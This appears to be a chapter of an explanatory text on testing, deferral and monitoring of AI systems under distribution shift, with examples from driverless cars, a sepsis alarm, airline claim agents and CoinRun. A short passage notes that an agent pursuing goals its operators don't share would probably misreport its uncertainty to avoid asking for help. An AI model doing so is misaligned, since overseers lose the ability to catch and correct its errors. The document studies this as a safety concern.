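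Part of the justification can come from the design. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system that only stops the car might be easier to verify than the learned software it protects. A developer's record with earlier products helps less. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all $n$ earlier projects and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, this is 92%, provided the new project resembles the old ones.

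Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but noted that doubts about the test software matter more in such tests. The simulator has to reproduce real conditions, and the software that checks the results has to recognise failures. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that a simulator misrepresents how cameras behave in heavy rain, a billion simulated miles without a failure would not reduce that doubt. The engineers can reduce it by comparing simulated results with results from real drives in the rain.

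### Conditions that tests rarely meet

A long test can miss a serious weakness if it appears only in rare conditions. Suppose one trip in 10,000 meets a flooded underpass, where a driverless car fails 20% of the time. The chance of this failure on any trip is 0.00002, so the chance that 10,000 trips show no such failure is

$$(1-0.00002)^{10{,}000} \approx 82\%$$

In 37% of such tests, the car never meets a flooded underpass. The company would need about 150,000 test trips for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If it then sells a million trips a month, it can expect about 20 of them to fail this way.

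The remedy is to sample by condition. Testers who deliberately create the flooded underpass need only 14 trials for a 96% chance of at least one failure. To estimate the overall failure rate, they test each condition separately and weight the results by how often it occurs in use:

$$p = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of trips that meet condition $i$ and $p_i$ is the failure rate there. The shares have to come from real trips in the new domain. If flooding affects one trip in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000, it contributes five times as much to the overall rate.

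Engineers can do the same in simulation through importance sampling. They generate rare dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then correct the results for the true frequency. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that other researchers have already applied this method to driverless cars.

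Averaging the limits from separate conditions can overstate the overall limit. Suppose five conditions each account for a fifth of trips, and the car completes 600 trips in each without failure. The rule of three gives a limit of 0.5% for each condition, so their weighted average is also 0.5%. But the 3,000 trips together are in the right proportions and support an overall limit of 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for compounding pessimism in this way. The separate limits are still the right ones for judging each condition.

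Testers can deliberately test only the conditions they have thought of, so they should also keep a random sample of trips to roughly measure what their list omits. If five of 10,000 sampled trips each met a condition seen on no other trip, the chance that the next trip meets a new condition is about five in 10,000.

### Evidence after a fix

Suppose an airline's agent fails one of 2,995 test requests. The team corrects the fault, and the agent then handles that request properly. The team still can't claim 2,995 successful trials, because most of them tested the old version, and the new one might fail where the old one succeeded. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. They think the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

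How much the old trials still count depends on what the fix could have changed. If the team added a rule that blocks refunds above $500, trials that never reached that rule remain valid. If it retrained the model, any answer could have changed. Rerunning the old requests takes little effort and may reveal new faults, but the team has already used those requests to find and fix problems, so they are no longer a fair sample.

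Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing a cautious assessor would need after such a change. In their example, a car assessed with the favourable 90% prior has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The company then updates the software or moves the car to another city. The extra distance the car must drive to support the claim again depends on how confident the assessor is that the change did not increase the death rate.

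| Confidence that the car is at least as safe after the change | Extra clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the original 69 million. The assessor's 90% confidence that the car had met its design goal applied only before the change, and a weaker belief replaced it.

Evidence from an old setting also has diminishing returns. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a car completes 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. The assessor's confidence is 84% with no scenarios from the old setting, and only about 90% with a thousand failure-free ones. Further scenarios from the old setting add very little.

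Fixing faults as they appear usually makes software more reliable, but progress slows because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and nearly twelve times as much running time (74,364 units), the estimate was less than four times as long, at 1,054 units.

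### Using a test set again

A test set also becomes less informative when developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a sepsis alarm on the same 300 septic patients, and each version would detect 85% of cases in the long run. If their results are independent, the highest score will average about 89% by chance, although that version is no better than the others. Similar versions make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

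Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). A program keeps the test data hidden from the developers and compares each version's scores on the test and training data. If the two scores are close, the program reports only the training score, so the developers learn almost nothing specific to the test data. Otherwise, it reports the test score with random noise added. This lets the developers safely make many more comparisons, but they need new test data once the two scores have disagreed a set number of times.

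Reusing ImageNet's test set seems to have done little harm, since Recht and colleagues thought reuse an unlikely cause of the lower scores on their rebuilt test set. This is partly because the original test set is large. With 50,000 images, choosing the best of 1,000 models that all have a true accuracy of 75% would inflate its score by only about 0.6 percentage points. Reuse could inflate scores much more at a hospital that has only 300 septic patients to test on.

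Tests of language models have an additional problem, because the models' training data may include the test questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8k, a widely used public test. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the text of the old ones. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Those results are old, but the ARC Prize Foundation has more recently raised a similar concern about its own earlier benchmarks. New or private questions are therefore better evidence than a public test, as long as developers don't tune their models to those too.

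### A test plan for the sepsis alarm

Suppose the developers have retrained the alarm because the original missed too many septic patients at hospital B. The hospital now has to decide whether the new version meets its limits of one missed case in ten and four false alarms for every true one.

The hospital sets aside the records of 10,000 patients, about 300 of whom had sepsis. It admits that many patients in ten weeks, but it takes the records from across a year to include different seasons. The records come from before staff used any alarm, so treatment prompted by an alarm can't have changed the outcomes. The developers choose the cut-off using other records and never see these. Each patient counts once, however many readings the record contains.

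A representative sample would include too few transplant patients, who make up 1% of admissions and take drugs that suppress fever. If 6% of them develop sepsis, the sample would contain about six cases, and the alarm could miss all six and still pass overall. The hospital therefore collects 60 septic transplant cases from about two years of records. Sixty cases are still too few to support a 10% limit without rejecting many good alarms, so the hospital tests a weaker claim for this group.

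| Group | Cases | Claim at 95% confidence | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All septic patients | about 300 | Misses at most 10% | At most 21 missed out of 300 |
| Septic transplant patients | 60 | Misses at most 20% | At most 6 missed |
| Patients with an alarm | about 1,300 | At most four false alarms for every true one | At most 3.5 false alarms for every true one |

The pass rules are stricter than the claims to allow for chance. An alarm that misses 10% of septic patients has a 4.6% chance of passing the first rule, which allows at most 21 misses out of 300. The chance of passing is about 95% for an alarm that misses 5%, but only slightly better than even for one that misses 7%. The hospital adjusts this rule if the final number of septic patients is not 300. It leaves the extra transplant cases out of the overall figures because they would count too heavily.

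Doctors who cannot see the alarm's output confirm each recorded case of sepsis and review a random sample of the other patients, because the original staff may have missed some cases. The hospital counts patients the alarm missed separately from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad found that logs which don't distinguish the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious.

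The alarm has to pass all three rules. If it passes the other two but fails on transplant patients, the hospital can leave that unit out and keep its existing checks there. If it fails overall and the developers change it, they need a new set of patients for the next test. A second attempt also gives a bad alarm another chance to pass by luck. If the hospital wants to allow two attempts, it can lower the first limit from 21 missed patients to 19 in each attempt. The total chance of accepting an alarm that misses more than 10% then stays below 5%.

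## Handing unfamiliar cases to a person or a safe default

A system that fails its test overall may still be accurate enough on most cases. If it can identify the rest, it can pass them to a person or use a safe default, such as holding a payment until someone reviews it. This practice, known as deferral, depends on how well the system identifies the cases it would get wrong.

### Answering only when confident

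In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and defers otherwise. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among answered cases, but also lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers.

The costs of mistakes and referrals determine the best threshold. Suppose an airline uses a model to decide compensation claims. A wrong decision costs $500, and referring a claim to a clerk costs $10. If the model is right with probability $q$, letting it decide costs $500(1-q)$ on average, which is less than the cost of a referral when

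$$q > 1 - \frac{10}{500} = 98\%$$

The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims at different thresholds. The model is 99.5% confident on 600 of them, 97% on 200, 90% on 150 and 60% on 50. The figures assume that the model's confidence is accurate and that clerks make no mistakes.

| Model decides | Claims decided | Wrong decisions | Error rate among them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% | $22,000 |
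| Above 80% confidence | 950 | 24 | 2.5% | $12,500 |
| Above 95% | 800 | 9 | 1.1% | $6,500 |
| Above 98% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | $5,500 |
| None | 0 | 0 | | $10,000 |

Suppose the airline enters a new market, where the model is still 99.5% confident on 600 claims but gets only 95% of them right. It makes 30 wrong decisions instead of 3, and the total cost rises to $19,000, nearly twice the cost of sending every claim to a clerk. The model learned both its answers and its confidence in the old domain, so both can be wrong in the new one. Relying on a shortcut can also make a model more confident in its mistakes.

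A model's confidence can be useful even when it is too high or too low. Plaut and his colleagues gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, and measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen answer. Models tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better. But their confidence helped to predict which answers were right, especially in more capable models. For example, a model that gave 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one would be poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 85% would separate the two perfectly.

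The airline can therefore reset the confidence threshold using claims from the new market. If it chooses the threshold beforehand, it needs 149 of these claims above the threshold, all decided correctly, to support an error rate of at most 2% for such claims. This works only if confidence still separates right from wrong decisions in the new market, and recent agents haven't consistently become better at separating them.

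### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model and doesn't need calibrated confidence. For example, an airline that can pay a claim in full, pay part of it or refuse it might want the set to contain the right decision at least 90% of the time.

1. The airline takes 99 past claims that the model did not train on and whose right decisions it knows.
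2. It gives each claim a score, equal to one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right decision. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.80.
4. For a new claim, it includes every decision whose score would be at most 0.80, meaning every decision to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

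If the model gives the three decisions probabilities of 93%, 5% and 2%, the set contains only full payment, and the airline can pay automatically. If the probabilities are 55%, 40% and 5%, the set contains two decisions and a clerk chooses between them.

In general, with $n$ past cases and an acceptable miss rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

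The guarantee requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means every order of them is equally likely. The new claim's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right decision.

The 90% is an average over all claims, including those that go to a clerk. If 800 of 1,000 claims get a single decision, the 100 expected misses could all be among those 800, so the airline could be wrong on 12.5% of the claims it decides automatically. It should measure that error rate separately.

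Claims from a new market are generally not exchangeable with the old ones. If the new claims are harder for the model and 30% of the right decisions score above 0.80, the sets contain the right decision only 70% of the time, though the sets might not look unusual.

A weighted version of the method can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. It weights each past case by how much more common its inputs are in the new domain:

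$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The method also gives the new case a weight and, as a precaution, places that weight at the highest possible score. The cut-off is the score at which the running total reaches 90% of all the weight.

Suppose international claims were 10% of the old market and are 50% of the new one, and nothing else about the inputs differs. An international claim gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a domestic one a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so one past international claim counts as much as nine domestic ones. If 10 of the 99 past claims are international, the weighted sample is about as informative as 36 equally weighted claims.

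If only 1% of the old claims were international, the 99 past claims would include about one. A new international claim would then carry a third of the total weight. The past claims would carry the other two-thirds, which is less than the required 90%, so the set would contain all three decisions and every international claim would go to a clerk. This is sensible, but the airline could not automate any decisions for half of its new market.

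The weighted version therefore needs enough overlap between the two domains and a good estimate of how the inputs have changed. It can't correct for concept shift, such as different compensation rules; for that, the airline needs new decisions to calibrate on.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

A detector of unfamiliar input is meant to recognise cases unlike the training data. One method, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map ordinary inputs close to a single point, then treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity. Another trains an ensemble of models and checks whether their outputs disagree.

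*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether signals like these could help the CoinRun agent that had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, acted as the expert. At any step, the first agent could ask for help, and the expert would choose the first agent's next action. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared different rules for when to ask, with the agent asking equally often under each rule.

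Under five rules, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain about its next action. Under one of them, it asked when the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. All five rules led to better results than giving the agent no help. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin, and mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall.

Deep SVDD did better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the five uncertainty rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking brought help earlier in the level, before the agent made its mistake.

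To see whether better rules were possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two on the changed levels, which a developer usually couldn't do before deployment. Both did far better than every other rule. The one that used the raw image triggered a request for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which used only the agent's internal representation, did so 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and its requests tended to come near ledges. The researchers infer that the agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all, in which case a rule that relies on that state could not detect that the coin had moved.

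In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The baseline handed randomly chosen levels to the expert from the start. Two simple rules did best, though with only moderate success. One was to ask when the agent's highest action probability was low, and the other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. The ensemble and Deep SVDD did not beat the baseline.

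The low-probability rule did worse than random asking in the first study. The change in control may explain why it did better here, since asking for help late, at the wall, is more useful if the expert can then finish the level.

Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step works in CoinRun because an agent that misses the coin keeps playing. Suppose the probability is 0.5%. An agent that collects the coin after 60 steps has had a 26% chance of asking, compared with 92% for one that misses the coin and stays at the wall until step 500. The agent therefore gets most of its help on levels where it is stuck, and waiting at the wall does no harm. If it instead fell off a cliff after 60 steps, there would be a 74% chance that it hadn't asked for help before falling. Plaut suggests changing the game so that reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, which would test whether an agent following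 a given rule can ask in time.

These results come from one game with a very subtle shift. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place differs from the changes such detectors usually have to find. The detectors may work better on a camera covered in mud, but a developer can't assume that a detector that passes that test will also detect a wrong goal.

Language-model agents can also stop when they judge a task too risky. Plaut reports an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) with 12 models and 144 tool-use tasks. Telling the agents to quit if they could not rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness score by only 0.03. A language model did the scoring. The researchers had not yet tested a general instruction to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused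 the whole improvement.

### What help from a mentor can guarantee

Learning by trial and error is unsuitable where one action can cause an irreparable error. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can ask a mentor instead. When asked, the mentor shows what they would do in the current situation, and the agent gets no other feedback. The aim is for the agent to get through all $T$ decisions without an irreparable error almost as often as the mentor would, while asking in a shrinking share of cases.

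The main assumption is local generalisation, which means that advice about one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding an irreparable error if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's action there. For any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the advice becomes less safe with distance. For instance, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

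This assumption is not enough without a limit on how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be. Suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has one right action out of two, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help predict it in another. If $L$ is 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks about only a few sections has to guess in the rest, where it is wrong half the time. Over a million decisions, its chance of avoiding an irreparable error is about $e^{-12.5}$, or 4 in a million, while the mentor is always safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of decisions, approaching zero as $T$ grows, faces near-certain disaster.

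The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. For some families, the situations must also be partly random, so that an opponent can't choose each one exactly.

The algorithm combines a standard online learner, which limits the number of mistakes, with a similarity check, which limits the danger of each one. The learner predicts the mentor's action, and asks the mentor at random now and then to improve its predictions. Before the agent acts on a prediction, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor.

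If $n$ features describe a situation, the upper limit on the total gap between the mentor's and the agent's chance of avoiding disaster over a whole deployment of length $T$ shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. It can shrink as deployments get longer because the agent knows $T$ in advance and uses a stricter similarity check when $T$ is larger.

The number of questions grows at most roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents a new algorithm that reduces this bound to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table shows how many times longer a deployment would have to be to halve the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help, if the number of questions grew at these rates.

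| Features | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion | 4.2 million |

A hospital patient's record has far more than ten features, so the guarantee that questions become rare has little practical value unless a few features capture most of what matters.

The 2025 paper also covers agents that cannot start again and whose actions permanently change the situations they meet later. Under similar assumptions, it proves that the gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's grows more slowly than $T$, as does the number of questions the agent asks. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first such proof for an unknown environment with an unlimited number of possible situations.

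The agent still needs an exact measure of how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. The CoinRun detectors illustrate how hard it is to build a measure that reflects what matters. The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can satisfy it and still cause a disaster.

### Learning without help

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considered an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. If it declines, it earns 0 and doesn't learn what acting would have earned. If it acts, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows how far each case is from a familiar one where acting is beneficial, and the reward for acting can change only gradually with that distance.

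The agent has to be cautious from the start, because an agent that always acts on its first case can have an infinite expected loss if very distant cases are common enough. But if every case is far from the familiar one, even a cautious agent has no safe experiment that can show whether acting is worthwhile, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret falls to zero.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted radius of $\ln T$ around the familiar case and divides the region inside into small cells. It acts in each cell until the results show that acting there is harmful, and always declines outside the region. If cases come independently from one fixed source, its total regret is at most of the order of

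$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\bar{\nu}(\ln T)$$

ignoring constants. Here $\bar{\nu}(\ln T)$ is the share of cases at or beyond the trusted radius, where the agent may miss good opportunities. Average regret falls to zero eventually, but very slowly when there are many features.

The algorithm learns by making mistakes inside the region, so those mistakes must be tolerable. For a million decisions, the region's radius is about 14. If the reward can fall by 1 for each unit of distance, a single trial near the edge could lose about 14 times the most that any decision can gain. An airline might accept such a loss on refunds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only relative to a fixed number of decisions, since enough later gains can outweigh any loss. The model therefore does not fit errors that kill someone, because later gains cannot make up for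 a death.

### Slow reviewers and unsafe stops

Handing cases to people works only if those people have time to deal with them, and referrals rise as the domain becomes less familiar. Suppose the airline's agent handles 10,000 requests a day and refers 10% of them. If each referral takes a clerk six minutes, the airline needs 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 clerks. If the agent refers 40% in a new market, the airline needs 50 clerks. With only 13, the queue grows by about 3,000 requests a day, and managers will be tempted to lower the confidence threshold so that the agent refers fewer cases, just when it is least reliable.

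Some decisions can't wait for a person to respond, even when one is available. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour covers 880 feet in the ten seconds that a remote operator might need to understand the scene. Plaut accepts that people may respond too slowly and that one supervisor can serve only a limited number of agents. He argues that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision, though he expects commercial pressure to deploy agents with none.

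Clerks may also approve suggestions by reflex. If a clerk catches a share $d$ of the model's wrong decisions, a referral prevents less harm, and the threshold becomes

$$q > 1 - \frac{10}{500\,d}$$

If the clerk catches only half of the mistakes, the threshold falls from 98% to 96%. The airline should then refer fewer claims, because many $10 reviews would cost more than they save. Half of the mistakes in the referred claims would still go through, so raising the threshold can't make up for careless review.

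The airline can measure $d$ by adding claims to the clerks' queue with suggestions it knows are wrong. It can also have clerks record their own decision before they see the model's, which makes it harder to approve suggestions by reflex but takes more time.

An agent that pursues a goal its operators don't share may avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. He means asking for help to be part of training an agent that is unsure of its objective and so has a reason to ask, not a way to catch a deceptive one.

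When no person is available, the system needs a default that is safe in its current situation. Stopping or giving no result is often a poor choice. A car that stops on a railway crossing puts itself in more danger, and a surgical robot can't safely let go halfway through a cut. An agent that quits while moving customer records between databases may leave some of them in neither. If a sepsis alarm gives no result, a nurse may assume the patient is well.

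The safe default can change during a task. An agent moving records can stop without harm until it deletes the first old copy, so it should ask a person before then. After that, restoring the old copies or finishing the move may be safer than stopping, and developers have to prepare and test both.

### Restricting where the system operates

A cruder alternative is to fix in advance which cases the system may handle. The airline might let its agent decide only domestic claims below $200 in one language, and send everything else to clerks. Companies similarly restrict driverless cars to particular areas and weather.

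Such a limit doesn't depend on the model's confidence or on a detector of unfamiliar input. Ordinary software can check a claim's amount and route, and it will keep a $5,000 claim away from the model even if the model's confidence is high. Staff can also test the system on the permitted cases and estimate in advance how many others they will have to handle.

The limit is crude because it uses only conditions that someone thought to list and can check. It sends many easy international claims to clerks, and it lets through a domestic claim after an unprecedented airport closure. In CoinRun, a rule restricting the agent to familiar kinds of level would have allowed the levels with a misplaced coin, because everything else about them was normal. For claims within the limit, the airline can also use a confidence threshold to catch some of these cases, but it still needs clerks to check a random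 sample of the claims the model decides with high confidence.

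## Releasing in stages and monitoring: driverless cars and hospital software

A system that has passed its tests and refers hard cases to people may still fail in ways that nobody tested for. Organisations can release it gradually, so that early mistakes affect few people, and keep measuring its error rate afterwards.

### Four stages of release

| Stage | What the system does | What to show before moving on |
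|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Answers live cases, but nobody sees or acts on the answers | Live data reach it correctly, and its error rate on current cases is within the limits |
| Supervised use | Makes suggestions, and a person decides | Reviewers catch its mistakes and have time to do so |
| Limited use | Acts alone on a small share of cases | Errors stay within the limits, and staff can find them, reverse them and switch the system off |
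| General use | Acts alone on every permitted case | The error rate stays within the limits for as long as the system runs |

Silent running reveals faults that tests on old records miss. For example, a hospital's archive may list a blood result under the time the sample was taken, even though the live system receives it two hours later. A model tested on the archive would seem to warn staff earlier than it can on the ward. Silent running is less informative about systems whose actions change what happens next. While a person drives, a car's software can record that it would have braked, but not how the driver behind would have reacted.

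During supervised use, staff should record each suggestion before anyone corrects it. If clerks correct nine out of ten of an agent's wrong refunds, the refunds that customers receive will contain far fewer errors than the agent's suggestions, so they won't show how accurate the agent will be once clerks stop checking its work.

Limited use reduces the damage from common faults. Suppose an airline gets 10,000 requests a day and lets its agent handle 100 of them. A fault that affects 5% of requests and goes unnoticed for three days causes 15 mistakes instead of 1,500. The airline should pick the 100 at random from the permitted requests, because results on hand-picked easy ones won't apply to the rest. Random selection also allows a fair comparison between the agent's results and those of clerks on the same days.

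Rare faults take much longer to appear in a small release. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the airline would see it about once a day in general use, but only once every 100 days in the limited stage.

### A monitoring rule

Suppose a team reviews 500 cases a week and expects 2% of them to be wrong, which is 10 errors. The number will vary by chance, so the team raises an alarm only in a week with at least 20 errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance of an alarm in any week is

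$$P(X \ge 20) = \sum_{k=20}^{500}\binom{500}{k}p^k(1-p)^{500-k}$$

and the average wait is one week divided by this chance. The table compares this rule with a more sensitive one.

| True error rate | Chance of alarm per week, at 20 errors | Average wait | Chance of alarm per week, at 16 errors | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (as expected) | 0.3% | 6 years | 5% | 21 weeks |
| 3% | 12% | 8 weeks | 43% | 2.3 weeks |
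| 4% (doubled) | 53% | 1.9 weeks | 85% | 1.2 weeks |

If the error rate doubles, an alarm set at 20 errors goes off after about two weeks on average, during which the system makes about 20 more mistakes than expected. An alarm set at 16 goes off less than a week sooner but produces a false alarm every five months. The lower threshold is much better at detecting a rise to 3%, so the choice depends on how much harm such a rise would do and how much work each false alarm causes.

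The total error count can hide a complete failure in a small group. If the system starts to get every case wrong in a group that makes up 1% of cases, the weekly count rises from 10 to about 15, and an alarm set at 20 takes about eight weeks to go off. A separate count for that group would show five errors in five cases in the first week.

The rule also depends on people finding the errors. Suppose the true error rate doubles just as reviewers become less careful and miss half of the errors. They still record about 10 a week, so the alarm is no more likely to go off than if nothing had changed.

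### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo runs driverless taxis in a growing number of American cities. In late 2025 it began driverless operation in Miami and announced that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would follow within weeks. It admitted public riders the next year. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* describes its standard approach to each new city. The company compares its cars' driving with a proven baseline to find local differences, refines the software where necessary, validates it on real roads and in simulation, and delivers the changes through its regular releases.

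Waymo says it finds fewer local differences in each new city than in the last. That would be good evidence that its system transfers to new cities, but in its announcement the company doesn't list the differences or say how well the cars must drive before it removes the human driver.

Waymo also expands in steps, both in who can ride and where. In October 2026 it opened its San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa services to everyone, after carrying hundreds of thousands of riders there earlier in the year (Waymo, 2026). The same month, it started trips to the Las Vegas airport, offering them first to its existing riders in the city.

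Before each software release, Waymo decides whether the new version is safe enough using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025) sets out Waymo's criteria for this decision, which include predicted collision risk, performance in collision-avoidance tests and compliance with traffic rules. As part of this assessment, Waymo compares its software's collision avoidance to that of a modelled human driver who is sober and watching the hazard. This is a stricter standard than average human driving, which includes driving while drunk or looking at a phone.

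International rules take a similar approach. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that a UN regulation and an EU regulation both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The paper criticises both regulations for not making clear how developers should handle concerns that overall accident statistics don't capture.

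### Crash results at 270 million miles

In September 2026 Waymo published results for 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
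| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance could hardly explain a difference this large. The 95% interval for a count of three runs up to about nine, and nine crashes would still be 85% fewer than expected.

The comparison group is all human-driven passenger vehicles on the same kinds of street in the same areas, including old cars and cars with drunk drivers. A careful driver in a new car would presumably do better than the group's average. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

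Human crash rates depend heavily on location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A driverless car that matched Phoenix's human drivers would therefore look 71% safer than a human if it were compared with drivers in San Francisco. Crash rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive.

Waymo can't make the same correction for time of day, because the available data on human mileage are annual averages. Crashes are more common late at night, so if Waymo's cars drive at night more than other traffic does, the benchmark is too low and the results understate Waymo's advantage. A service that ran mostly in the daytime would look safer than it is.

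Human drivers don't report some crashes to police, so Waymo also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, rather than 82%.

Waymo produced the analysis and has an interest in its results. Outsiders can check much of it, because the crashes come from reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, Waymo publishes its data, and its methods have been peer reviewed. The data have larger limits. They leave out freeways, snow and Waymo's newest cities. They also don't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths, since only about three deaths would be expected over this distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. And they combine many versions of the software, so a good average doesn't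 show that the latest version is safe.

### Passing stopped school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains how the new software and this feature interacted. A car would stop for a bus with flashing red lights, wrongly conclude that it was in the bus's way, and drive on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

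The first known case was on 22 September. In October Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. The company installed a fix gradually between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first case, but others noticed the problem too. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded the violations. The school district counted 19 and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when pupils travel. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo told the district in writing on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may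 not have had the fix yet, since the rollout took until 17 November.

On 24 November, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it would suspend service at those times and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service.

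The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that the worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while pupils were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

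That failure had a different cause from the one in the recall report. The software stopped and asked a person about a case it was unsure of, as designers of deferral hope it will, but the person was wrong. Fixing the software's faulty reasoning about blocked buses could not prevent this. To know whether it has solved a problem, a company should therefore count how often the harmful outcome occurs, whatever its cause, as well as check that the known fault has gone.

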